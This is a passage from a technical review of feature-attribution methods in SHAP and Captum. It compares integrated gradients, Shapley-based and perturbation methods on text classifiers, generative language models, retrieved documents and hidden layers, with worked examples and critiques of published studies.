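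SHAP and Captum may also explain different outputs of the same classifier. A standard Hugging Face sentiment pipeline returns probabilities, and SHAP explains those unless the user asks for log-odds. Captum users often explain one class's logit. Poché and colleagues made logits the default in Interpreto because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes. For a two-class classifier, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, so Captum users can explain that difference to target the same output as SHAP's log-odds option.

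SHAP's and Captum's scores should have the same total if both libraries explain the same output, use a mask-token baseline and leave special tokens unchanged. Exact Shapley values for a 14-token sentence take 16,384 forward passes. Computing them is practical for a few sentences and shows how much of any disagreement comes from SHAP's grouping of tokens.

### Agreement, plausibility and faithfulness

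Studies of text explanations ask three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Property | What a study compares the scores with |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Another method's scores for the same tokens |
| Plausibility | The words that people consider important |
| Faithfulness | The change in the output when tokens are removed |

Suppose a hate speech classifier reacts mainly to the word "refugees", even in friendly posts. For a hateful post, an explanation that ranks "refugees" first is faithful to the model but implausible, because people would highlight the insults. IG and SHAP might agree in ranking the word first. The low plausibility would then come from a fault in the model, which a method that highlighted the insults would hide.

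Most of the vocabulary for evaluating explanations of text classifiers dates from 2020, when Jacovi and Goldberg argued for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER, a set of text tasks with human-marked evidence. In their 2022 text experiments, Krishna and colleagues measured only agreement between explanation methods. Later studies added tests on fine-tuned transformers, and one avoided sampling error by calculating exact Shapley values for short sentences.

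### A test against human highlights

In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) tested plausibility on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Annotators had labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful and marked the words that justified the label. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with better pretraining) and a modified RoBERTa. The modified model also learned to predict the marked words, and a second training signal discouraged it from storing which group a post was about.

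The tokens in each post were ranked by score, and each ranking was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the marked tokens come first. A random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that are marked, which averages 19% in this dataset, or about 35% if the average includes the posts without marked words.

| Model | IG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.43 |
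| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Modified RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.52 |

IG and SHAP put the three models in the same order, which supports the claim that the modified model's explanations match people's highlights better. However, two random orders of three models would match one time in six. The matching order is also weak evidence that IG and SHAP rank the words of a post alike. If people marked two words, one method could rank them first and second and the other could reverse them, and both would score 1 despite having different top words.

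Talukdar and colleagues suggest that the two methods can rank the models in the same order while giving scores on different scales. Their proof assumes that both methods' scores are strictly increasing functions of one underlying importance ranking. If that assumption held, IG and SHAP would have identical values in the table on the same posts, because the measure depends only on the order of the tokens. The gap between their values must come from different token rankings, different posts or both.

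The set-up could have caused either. The researchers scored 10,963 posts with IG but only 1,000 with SHAP. IG used a zero baseline with 50 steps, and took the norm over the embedding dimensions. SHAP used the text masker with 256 evaluations per post, enough to separate 16 tokens in a balanced hierarchy but not 32. They also set negative scores to zero, since a word that counts against the predicted class isn't evidence for it. This changed SHAP's scores but not IG's, which are norms and so never negative. A friendly word in a hateful post could therefore get zero from SHAP and a high score from IG.

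IG and SHAP also rank the target groups differently. For BERT, IG's explanations were least plausible for posts about refugees, averaging 0.47, while SHAP's average of 0.43 for that group was its third highest. Across all eight target groups, the Spearman correlation between the two methods' averages is only about 0.39. SHAP's averages are based on few posts per group, so much of this difference may be noise. Still, someone auditing the classifier could reach different conclusions about which group gets the least plausible explanations, depending on the method used.

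Training on the marked words raised plausibility even without the second signal, from 0.55 to 0.58 for IG and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP. This may mean the model learned to rely on the same words as people, but the study didn't test faithfulness, so it can't confirm that. The classification results are also inconsistent, with the ordinary RoBERTa model's accuracy given as 0.69 in one table and 0.75 in another.

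### Tests that remove the highest-ranked words

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) examined whether attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token in a transformer draws on every other token, could replace the many forward passes that Shapley values require. They tested faithfulness on BERT classifiers for film sentences (SST-2), film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News).

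The two main measures were comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when mask tokens replace the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. Each cell of the table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Method | SST-2, at most 15 tokens | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
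|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.215, 0.145 | not feasible | not feasible | not feasible |
| SHAP | 0.216, 0.138 | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |
| Attention from the classification token, times gradient | 0.209, 0.137 | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| Grad-SAM (all attention, times gradient) | 0.169, 0.166 | 0.152, 0.191 | 0.115, 0.229 | 0.086, 0.201 |
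| Attention from the classification token only | 0.132, 0.210 | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| Random scores | 0.074, 0.267 | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |

SHAP and exact Shapley values were nearly identical on the short sentences, so SHAP's approximation made almost no difference on these measures. The comprehensiveness scores understate the falls in probability because the formula divides by five, although only three of its terms can differ from zero. SHAP's 0.216 therefore corresponds to an average fall of 0.36 across those three terms.

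SHAP was clearly ahead of Grad-SAM on every dataset. The other gradient method, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, matched SHAP within the uncertainty on both versions of SST-2 and had much better comprehensiveness on IMDb. Eggen and colleagues present this method as a Shapley method, but it defines a coalition's value as the sum of its tokens' scores. Each token therefore adds the same amount to every coalition, and its Shapley value equals its original score. The method's results come from combining attention with gradients, not from the Shapley formula.

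The attention-based method's advantage over SHAP on IMDb may come partly from ranking tokens by absolute value. With that ranking, SHAP's top tokens could include the strongest complaint in a positive review, and masking that complaint would raise the positive probability and lower SHAP's comprehensiveness. The attention-based method discards negative gradients and gives no negative scores, so its top tokens include only words it scores as supporting the prediction. Ranking SHAP's scores from most positive to most negative would show how much this matters.

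The tests may also favour SHAP, because they replace tokens with mask tokens, much as SHAP does to compute its scores. Deleting words or replacing them with neutral ones would be a more independent check.

This study did not include integrated gradients (IG), Captum's central method, so it doesn't show that SHAP is more faithful than IG. Its gradient methods use gradients with respect to attention weights, whereas IG uses gradients with respect to embeddings.

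A few published examples show how much the rankings can differ for the same sentence. For "rarely has so much money delivered so little entertainment", SHAP's top two words were "little" and "money". The attention-based method in the table chose "little" and "so", and a related one chose "little" and "entertainment". Many readers would find the last pair the most plausible. A user can test which pair matters most to the classifier, which may be a different one, by masking each pair in turn and comparing the outputs.

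### KernelSHAP on reshaped text

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares IG, KernelSHAP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. It tests them on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. It concludes that IG gave the most stable and intuitive explanations, while SHAP's were noisy and sensitive to the background data.

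The conclusion about SHAP applies only to an unusual set-up. Kancharla ran KernelSHAP on "reshaped input representations" because of practical difficulties with text. KernelExplainer was designed for tables, where a column has the same meaning in every row. If the columns are token IDs, the third column may contain "great" in one sentence and "the" in another. To hide "great", the explainer would replace it with the third token of a background sentence, so "What a great movie" could become "What a the movie". A different background sentence could put a different word there, which is consistent with the reported sensitivity.

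SHAP's text masker avoids this by replacing hidden tokens with the same mask token each time. PartitionExplainer also involves no randomness, so it returns the same scores on every run if the model's outputs stay the same. Some of the instability in the comparison may therefore come from KernelSHAP's random sampling and the choice of background data. IG doesn't use sampling either, so it has a built-in advantage on repeated runs.

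The comparison also gives no sample size, faithfulness scores or measure of rank agreement. It defines faithfulness as whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, and it lists IG's highlighting of words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" as a strength. This is evidence that the highlights are plausible, but not that the model relied on those words. A stronger test would run IG and PartitionExplainer on the same few hundred SST-2 sentences with a shared mask baseline, report the correlation between their word rankings, and check both rankings by removing words in a way that neither method used.

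## Generative language models

A sentiment classifier returns one number per class, which an attribution method can divide among the input words. A generative language model instead produces text one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and adds it to the text. Before SHAP or Captum can explain an answer, the user has to choose a target text, a numerical score for that text, and the parts of the prompt that the score will be divided among.

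### Target text, score and prompt units

The target text is usually the model's answer, but it can be other text. A developer who wonders why a medical chatbot never suggested a blood test can use "You should have a blood test" as the target.

The usual score is the log-probability of the target. For a prompt x and target tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One forward pass over the prompt and target together gives all T terms of the sum, because the network computes next-token probabilities at every position. The attribution method changes the prompt, keeps the target fixed and measures how the sum changes.

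Keeping the target fixed can hide part of the prompt's influence. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the answer is "Paris. The Louvre is in Paris." Removing "France" makes the first "Paris" much less likely but hardly affects the second, since the first one is still in the model's input. The end of a long answer may therefore seem independent of the prompt.

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer to each changed prompt and score how similar that answer is to the original one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns text into a number a scalarizer, and investigate several. The choice of scalarizer affects the result. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-probability falls by 0.41, but a model that always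 picks the likeliest token still gives the same answer, so a similarity score assigns the sentence no importance.

The prompt units can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Small units give more detail but need more passes through the model, and removing them often leaves broken sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large units and then split them. With 20 sentences of 100 tokens each, a user could test every sentence and then only the tokens of the top two, which takes 220 changed prompts instead of the 2,000 needed to test every token.

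Attribution also requires deciding what replaces a missing unit. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing token as unknown and averages the probability of the response over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the model's probability for each one in context. This resembles the conditional definition of an absent feature and avoids implausible text, but the sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 in current models.

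### A five-slot prompt in Captum

Captum's LLMAttribution class lets the user write the replacements by hand. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the user supplies a template with five gaps ("_ lives in _, _ and is a _. _ personal interests include"), the values "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and the baselines that replace them, "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The target continuation is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." If the user gives no target, Captum explains the model's most likely continuation.

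Captum then fills the template with mixtures of values and baselines and computes the log-probability of the target for each. Every version is a readable sentence, which is a clear advantage over mask tokens, but some are odd, such as those where Sarah has "his" interests or Palm Coast is in Washington. A feature mask prevents this by switching the name and pronoun together and the city and state together, which leaves three features and eight coalitions.

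The result is a matrix with one row per prompt unit and one column per output token. The table shows the Shapley values that Miglani and colleagues report for the three interests, with a column of totals added:

| Prompt unit | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
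| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Palm Coast has the largest effect on both "golf" and "hiking", but the two effects nearly cancel, so it ranks last by the size of its total effect. A user who looked only at the attribution for the whole answer would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

Miglani and colleagues describe the scores as effects on probability. The golf column adds up to 3.13. If the scores are changes in log-probability, which is the default, the five details together make golf about 23 times as likely as the baseline details do. The scores also depend on the baselines. If the baseline city is Seattle, the negative hiking score for Palm Coast may mainly reflect Seattle's nearby mountains.

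Miglani and colleagues point out that "Dave" and "His" raise the score for golf and lower it for cooking, which may indicate gender bias. One prompt is weak evidence of bias, and a first name can also suggest age or class. Captum can draw replacements from a list of common names, so the result depends less on one name.

Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five methods that `LLMAttribution` accepts: feature ablation, Shapley value sampling, exact Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP give each prompt unit a single score for the whole target, so they can't produce a matrix of scores for each prompt unit and output token. For a prompt with five units, Shapley value sampling takes 125 evaluations if it samples 25 orders of adding the units, and exact Shapley values take 600 because they use all 120 orders. Only 32 different prompts exist, so storing each one's result would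 avoid repeated evaluations.

In a second example, Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews and asked whether a fifth, favourable one was positive. The Shapley values of the four reviews for the answer "Positive" were −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04. The only positive example had the most negative value, −0.28. If the scores are log-probabilities, as assumed before, the four reviews together cut the probability of "Positive" to 57% of what it was without examples.

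This doesn't necessarily mean that the examples made the model less likely to classify the review as positive, because "Positive" also becomes less likely if the model favours a different spelling or starts with a quotation mark. The log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative" would be a better score, and Captum accepts a custom function of the output logits.

### The gradient version

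LLMGradientAttribution is the corresponding class for gradient methods. It applies them to the token embeddings, as for a text classifier, and sums the scores over the embedding dimensions. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, both classes date from version 0.7, and version 0.8 added GradientSHAP and gradient times activation to LLMGradientAttribution.

| | LLMAttribution | LLMGradientAttribution |
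|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Probabilities of the target tokens | Gradients through the network |
| Methods | Ablation, two Shapley methods, LIME, KernelSHAP | IG, GradientSHAP, gradient times activation |
| Prompt units | Any pieces the user defines | Tokens |
| Matrix by output token | Yes, except for LIME and KernelSHAP | Yes |
| Work for the matrix | The same changed prompts serve every output token | One run of the method per output token |

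IG pairs each embedding in the prompt with one in the baseline, so the prompt and baseline must have the same number of tokens. For example, "Seattle" can't replace "Palm Coast" if the tokeniser splits them into different numbers of tokens. A template doesn't have this restriction, so the two classes often can't use the same baseline without adjustment.

Version 0.8 also let the perturbation methods cache keys and values, the intermediate results a transformer stores for text it has already processed. Without the cache, the transformer has to process the whole prompt again to score each token of an answer.

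Some published code no longer matches the library. Miglani and colleagues call the template class TextTemplateFeature, but its name in the release notes for 0.7 is TextTemplateInput. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* is a better starting point, since it applies both kinds of method to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The steps are the same for newer PyTorch models.

### The same prompt in SHAP

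The user passes a Hugging Face model and its tokeniser to SHAP's general Explainer class. SHAP then generates an answer with the model, fixes that answer as the target and runs PartitionExplainer on the prompt's tokens. SHAP has no templates, so it might hide "Palm" and keep "Coast" in the sentence about Dave. Generative models often have no mask token, so SHAP usually replaces hidden text with an ellipsis.

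SHAP also produces a matrix of prompt tokens by output tokens, but its TeacherForcing class computes the log-odds of each target token, log p − log(1 − p), where Captum uses log p. This can reverse a ranking. If word A raises the probability of one output token from 0.90 to 0.99, and word B raises that of another from 0.10 to 0.30, A has the larger effect in log-odds (2.40 against 1.35) but B has the larger effect in log p (1.10 against 0.10).

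| Score | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 1.35 |

Captum ranks word B first and SHAP ranks word A first, even though both describe the same changes. An advantage of log-probabilities is that their sum over the output tokens is the log-probability of the whole answer, while the sum of log-odds has no such meaning.

SHAP's support for recent models is uncertain. Version 0.45.1, from May 2024, fixed text generation with Falcon, a family of open models. The release notes for versions 0.48 to 0.52, from June 2025 to May 2026, list no changes to text generation. SHAP's text generation code may be stable, but Hugging Face has changed its library a great deal in that time, so new models need testing.

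Chat prompts have special markers around each speaker's turn, and a masker that treats the formatted prompt as ordinary text may hide those markers along with the words. The safest approach is to write a function that takes the user's text, adds the markers and returns the log-probability of the fixed answer. SHAP can then explain this function using the same score as Captum.

### What a 2,000-token prompt costs

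Suppose a 2,000-token prompt produces a 50-token answer, a forward pass takes 0.1 seconds and a backward pass takes 0.2 seconds.

| Method | Units | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 0 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 2,000 tokens | 50,000 | 0 | 83 minutes |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 20 sentences | 500 | 0 | 50 seconds |
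| IG, 50 steps, whole answer | 2,000 tokens | 50 | 50 | 15 seconds |
| IG, 50 steps, full matrix | 2,000 tokens | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12.5 minutes |

Integrated gradients (IG) is by far the fastest way to score all 2,000 tokens for the answer as a whole, but it loses this advantage when the user wants the matrix of scores for each target token. Perturbation methods such as feature ablation (also called leave-one-out) produce that matrix from the same passes that score the whole answer, because each pass already gives the log-probability of every target token.

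Leave-one-out can be faster than the table suggests. In most generative models, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the 1,500th token leaves the results for the first 1,499 valid. Reusing these results each time a token is removed saves about half the computation on average.

As with images, IG needs more memory than perturbation methods because it has to keep the layer outputs for the backward pass. A model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, its weights take 16 GB and its layer outputs for this prompt take 0.5 GB. Processing all 50 steps at once would add at least 26 GB, while processing one step at a time would add 0.5 GB plus whatever the network stores inside each layer.

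### Models behind an API

Many people use language models only through a company's API, which gives no access to gradients. This rules out IG and every other method in LLMGradientAttribution. Perturbation methods remain possible, but which ones can be used depends on what the API returns.

| What the user can get | What the user can run |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every method |
| Log-probability of any chosen text | Perturbation methods with the usual score |
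| Log-probabilities of generated tokens only | The usual score for very short answers |
| Text only | Perturbation methods with a similarity score |

Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or vendor API. Even an API that returns them may do so only for the tokens the model generates and a few alternatives. The user then can't reliably score the original answer under a changed prompt, because the model may generate something else. For a yes/no question, the user can often find both words among the alternatives and compare their log-probabilities.

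An open model on a remote server is easier to explain. *Add Remote LLM Support for Perturbation-Based Attribution via RemoteLLMAttribution and VLLMProvider* (GitHub contributor saichandrapandraju, 2025) proposed extending Captum's perturbation methods to remotely hosted models. SHAP's TeacherForcing class can explain a function that returns only text if the user supplies a second language model to estimate the log-odds, but the scores then partly reflect the second model.

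### TokenSHAP

TokenSHAP, a separate package, needs only text. It removes tokens from the prompt, generates a new response and compares it with the original using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024). The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of weighted counts, so it doesn't measure meaning. If all words have equal weight, "You should take aspirin" and "You should not take aspirin" have a similarity of 0.89, while "Yes" and "Certainly" have a similarity of 0.

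The method always uses every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other token combinations. Each token's score is the average similarity of the prompts that contain it minus the average similarity of those that don't. If the method uses only the one-token removals, it ranks tokens the same way as leave-one-out.

Even with every combination included, the difference between the two averages is a Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, rather than the Shapley value, because it gives all coalitions equal weight. Suppose token A adds 0.24 to the similarity on its own, and tokens B, C and D add 0.76 only when all three are present.

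| | A | B, C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.19 |

A ranks first by the difference of averages but last by Shapley value. TokenSHAP's scores also don't satisfy completeness in general, and the final normalisation step hides this.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the original words scored higher than the inserted ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model guessed the importance of each word, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should give a difference of about zero, so much of TokenSHAP's lead could be noise.

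They also found that adding random combinations improved on the one-token removals only when the sample covered at least 40% of all combinations. For a 20-token prompt, that means generating about 420,000 responses. On a realistic budget, leave-one-out would work as well.

### Random answers and llmSHAP

Another problem with scores based on new responses is that the same prompt can get different scores, because most chatbots choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects three properties of the Shapley value: completeness, equal scores for units that contribute equally to every coalition, and a score of zero for units that contribute nothing.

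The table shows which properties each variant keeps and how many responses it needs for ten prompt units if it follows the paper's procedures literally.

| Variant | Completeness | Equal scores | Zero score | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response for every comparison | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| One stored response per coalition | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three units | no | no | yes | 192 |
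| Leave-one-out, with one response to the full prompt | no | yes | yes | 11 |

Completeness normally holds because the value of each intermediate coalition appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If the model writes a new response each time a coalition is evaluated, the two values differ and leave a remainder. Averaging several responses per coalition shrinks the remainder but doesn't remove it.

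Caching the first response to each coalition restores exact cancellation. The scores then satisfy all three properties, but only for that one set of random responses. Another run would cache a different set and might rank the units differently. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

The guarantee of a zero score also applies only if the measured scores with and without a unit are identical for every coalition. Even if the word "please" has no effect on the model's probabilities, the responses with and without it are separate random draws, so "please" will usually get a nonzero score, with or without caching.

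The sliding window calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time, keeps the rest of the prompt in place and averages over the windows. The number of responses therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The method misses interactions between distant units, such as a name on the first page and a pronoun on the last.

Naudot and colleagues use a four-unit example to show that the window breaks two of the properties. The units a and b together are worth 1, b and c together are worth 1, all four are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. With windows of two, they get scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 for a, b, c and d. But they calculate these scores without the units outside the window, which their procedure keeps in. Following the procedure gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The conclusion still holds, since the corrected scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2 and differ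 for a and c, which play identical roles.

They also tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini by giving it lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for the likely disease. The stored-response scores stayed closest to those calculated with new responses, leave-one-out scores fluctuated most, and scores from a window of three fell in between. They compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity, which can be high even when the rankings differ. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have opposite orders but a cosine similarity of 0.71.

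Captum's default score, the log-probability of a fixed answer, avoids most of these difficulties because it involves no random choice of tokens. The user still has to decide which of the model's possible answers to explain. Reasoning models complicate this because they write a long chain of intermediate text before the answer. Naudot and colleagues note that generating repeated responses therefore takes a lot of computation. If the user keeps the intermediate text fixed, most of the credit may go to that text rather than the prompt.

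### Credit for retrieved documents

Search assistants put retrieved documents into the prompt and write an answer from them. If each document is one unit, even exact Shapley values can be feasible to compute, but this requires generating and grading a new answer for each subset of documents. *MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids this by keeping every document in the prompt. A language model splits the displayed answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is a weighted sum of the highest support score in the set for each key point.

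Shapley values for a maximum are easy to calculate. Suppose three documents have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for how well they support a key point. The first two both reach 0.6, so they split that amount and get 0.3 each. Only the first scores above 0.6, so it also gets the remaining 0.3. The Shapley values are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The calculation needs one sort per key point and no further calls to the language model.

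Patel and colleagues compared MaxShapley with KernelSHAP on three sets of questions, each with six candidate documents, using GPT-4.1 nano. On the MuSiQue questions, MaxShapley's top documents had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.88 with the documents people had marked as relevant. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as a full Shapley calculation. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality, and four to nine times as many, depending on the dataset, to match its rank correlation with the full calculation.

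KernelSHAP needed 81% of the full calculation (15 × 5.4%), so it saved little, because six documents form only 64 coalitions. The two methods also measure different things. KernelSHAP estimates how answer quality changes when documents are missing, while MaxShapley measures how well each document supports the answer. MaxShapley can therefore give a high score to a document that the model ignored.

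The full calculation isn't a perfect standard either. Patel and colleagues found that the grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent. This may help explain why MaxShapley matched the human labels more closely than the full calculation did on two of the three datasets.

Support may be the right thing to measure for paying publishers, because removal-based scores can give a good source no credit when the model already knew the fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training models on some of the documents and comparing the rankings before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43 across four removal-based and Shapley-based methods. Two random orders of six passages, the number per question in the dataset they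 built, would average about 0.31.

Trinh and colleagues count this inconsistency as a fault in the methods, which is fair if the score is meant to show which passages contain the evidence. But a method that measures dependence should change its ranking when the model has memorised a document, because the model then depends less on that document. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has memorised its content.

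### Leave-one-out with fewer calls

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out scores of all tokens without removing each one. It gives every token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (excluded from attention), which makes the log-probability of the answer a smooth function of the weights. The gradient of this function at zero gives a first estimate of every token's effect from one forward and one backward pass.

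The gradient is wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the weight, so the method also estimates the curvature. Let T be the matrix of second-order terms. The correction for token i is the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ, but calculating the whole matrix for a long prompt would be too expensive. Automatic differentiation can instead calculate the product Tr for a random vector r. If the entries of r are +1 or −1, then

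rᵢ · (Tr)ᵢ = Tᵢᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of Tᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ

The last sum averages to zero over many random vectors, leaving Tᵢᵢ for all tokens at once. Liaw and colleagues extend the idea to third-order terms and beyond by using complex random numbers. They then use ordinary removal for the few tokens with the largest expected errors.

For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Provably, no method with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, whether the prompt has 2,000 tokens or 200,000. The real number could be much higher because the formula omits a constant. Each call also computes gradients and higher derivatives as well as a forward pass.

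The result depends on an assumption called stability:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and r ≥ 1

T⁽ʳ⁾ contains the terms of order r, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of their squares, and α must not grow with the length of the prompt. High-order interactions must therefore shrink quickly. The first-order terms must also stay limited in total. If each of n tokens had the same effect c, their norm would be c√n, which grows without limit as n increases. The assumption suits questions answered by one passage better than tasks in which every sentence matters.

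Liaw and colleagues tested the method on one such question by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short news items and asking what colour a coating turns when heated. One item said that it turns blue. They removed this item exactly and used eight random vectors to estimate the effects of the other 11. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those from an earlier method with the same number of vectors. The estimated terms shrank from the first to the fourth order, as stability requires.

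The paper describes its experiments as "extremely minimal" and acknowledges that removing all 12 items directly might have been faster. The test doesn't show that stability holds for long prompts or large models. The method also needs gradients, so it can't help users of a closed API, who pay for every call and would benefit most from making fewer calls.

### Do gradient and Shapley rankings agree?

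None of these works measures how well gradient and Shapley rankings agree on a generative model. Miglani and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of method but do not compare their rankings, and Patel and colleagues report no gradient rankings. Neither Horovicz and Goldshmidt nor Naudot and colleagues use gradients.

The closest evidence is the "Bumfuzzle" experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which Shapley sampling gave the trigger word a far larger share of the attribution than IG did. But that result covers only one artificial trigger's share, not the order of the remaining words.

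Captum allows a fair comparison with a local model if both methods explain the log-probability of the same answer and use the same baseline, which has to replace each prompt token with exactly one other token so that IG can use it. The user adds up the IG scores within each of the 20 sentences and runs Shapley sampling on the same sentences. The IG scores and the Shapley values should add up to the same total before the user compares the rankings. With the timings above, one prompt would take 50 seconds for the Shapley values and 15 seconds for IG if the user treats the whole answer as a single output, so a hundred prompts would take less than two hours.

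## Hidden layers and internal features

An attribution method can divide a network's output among the values computed in its hidden layers, as well as among inputs such as columns, pixels or words. Developers use hidden-layer attributions to find the part of a network that causes an error, or to check whether a hidden unit that responds to a patient's sex affects a diagnosis.

Captum's layer attribution methods score every unit in a chosen hidden layer by its contribution to the model's output. Its neuron attribution methods score every input by its contribution to the activation of one hidden unit.

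### Conductance in the three-input network

Conductance measures how much of the IG attribution flows through a hidden unit. For a unit y, the formula is

Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line from baseline to input. One derivative measures how input i changes the unit, and the other how the unit changes the output.

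The three-input network has the hidden units h₁ = ReLU(−4x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃), h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃), and its output is 1 − 3h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃. At the input (0.8, 0.2, 0.9), the activations are 0, 0.1 and 5.8. With a zero baseline, conductance divides the change of −6 as follows:

| Hidden unit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Layer conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
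| h₂ | 1.6 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| h₃ | −1.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 | −5.8 |
| IG score | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −6 |

Captum's NeuronConductance class returns one unit's row, and LayerConductance returns the last column. In the column for feature 1, the effects through h₂ and h₃ cancel, so the feature's IG score is zero.

According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, LayerConductance uses 50 steps by default and can return the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the conductances and the full change in the model's output. The gap is worth requesting because in both examples in Captum's README, the layer conductances add up to 2% less than the full change, while the IG scores for the same inputs are accurate to within a millionth. A 2% gap suggests that the calculation missed one of the 50 steps, so more steps should shrink it.

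### Other layer and neuron methods

Captum also has layer versions of IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and ablation. These methods can give different results even for simple layers. Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x and y₂ = x², the output is y₁ · y₂, and x rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
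| Layer GradientSHAP, zero baseline, no noise | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Conductance follows a straight line in the input, along which y₂ lags behind y₁. Layer IG follows a straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline and for the input. Layer GradientSHAP, as Captum describes it, takes gradients along the input's line but multiplies them by the total change in each activation, so its attributions don't satisfy completeness when the activations change unevenly.

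Internal influence averages the gradients without multiplying them by any change. For the ReLU outputs of the three-input network, it gives −3, −2 and −1. The inactive unit h₁ therefore ranks first by absolute value, and the ranking is the reverse of layer conductance's.

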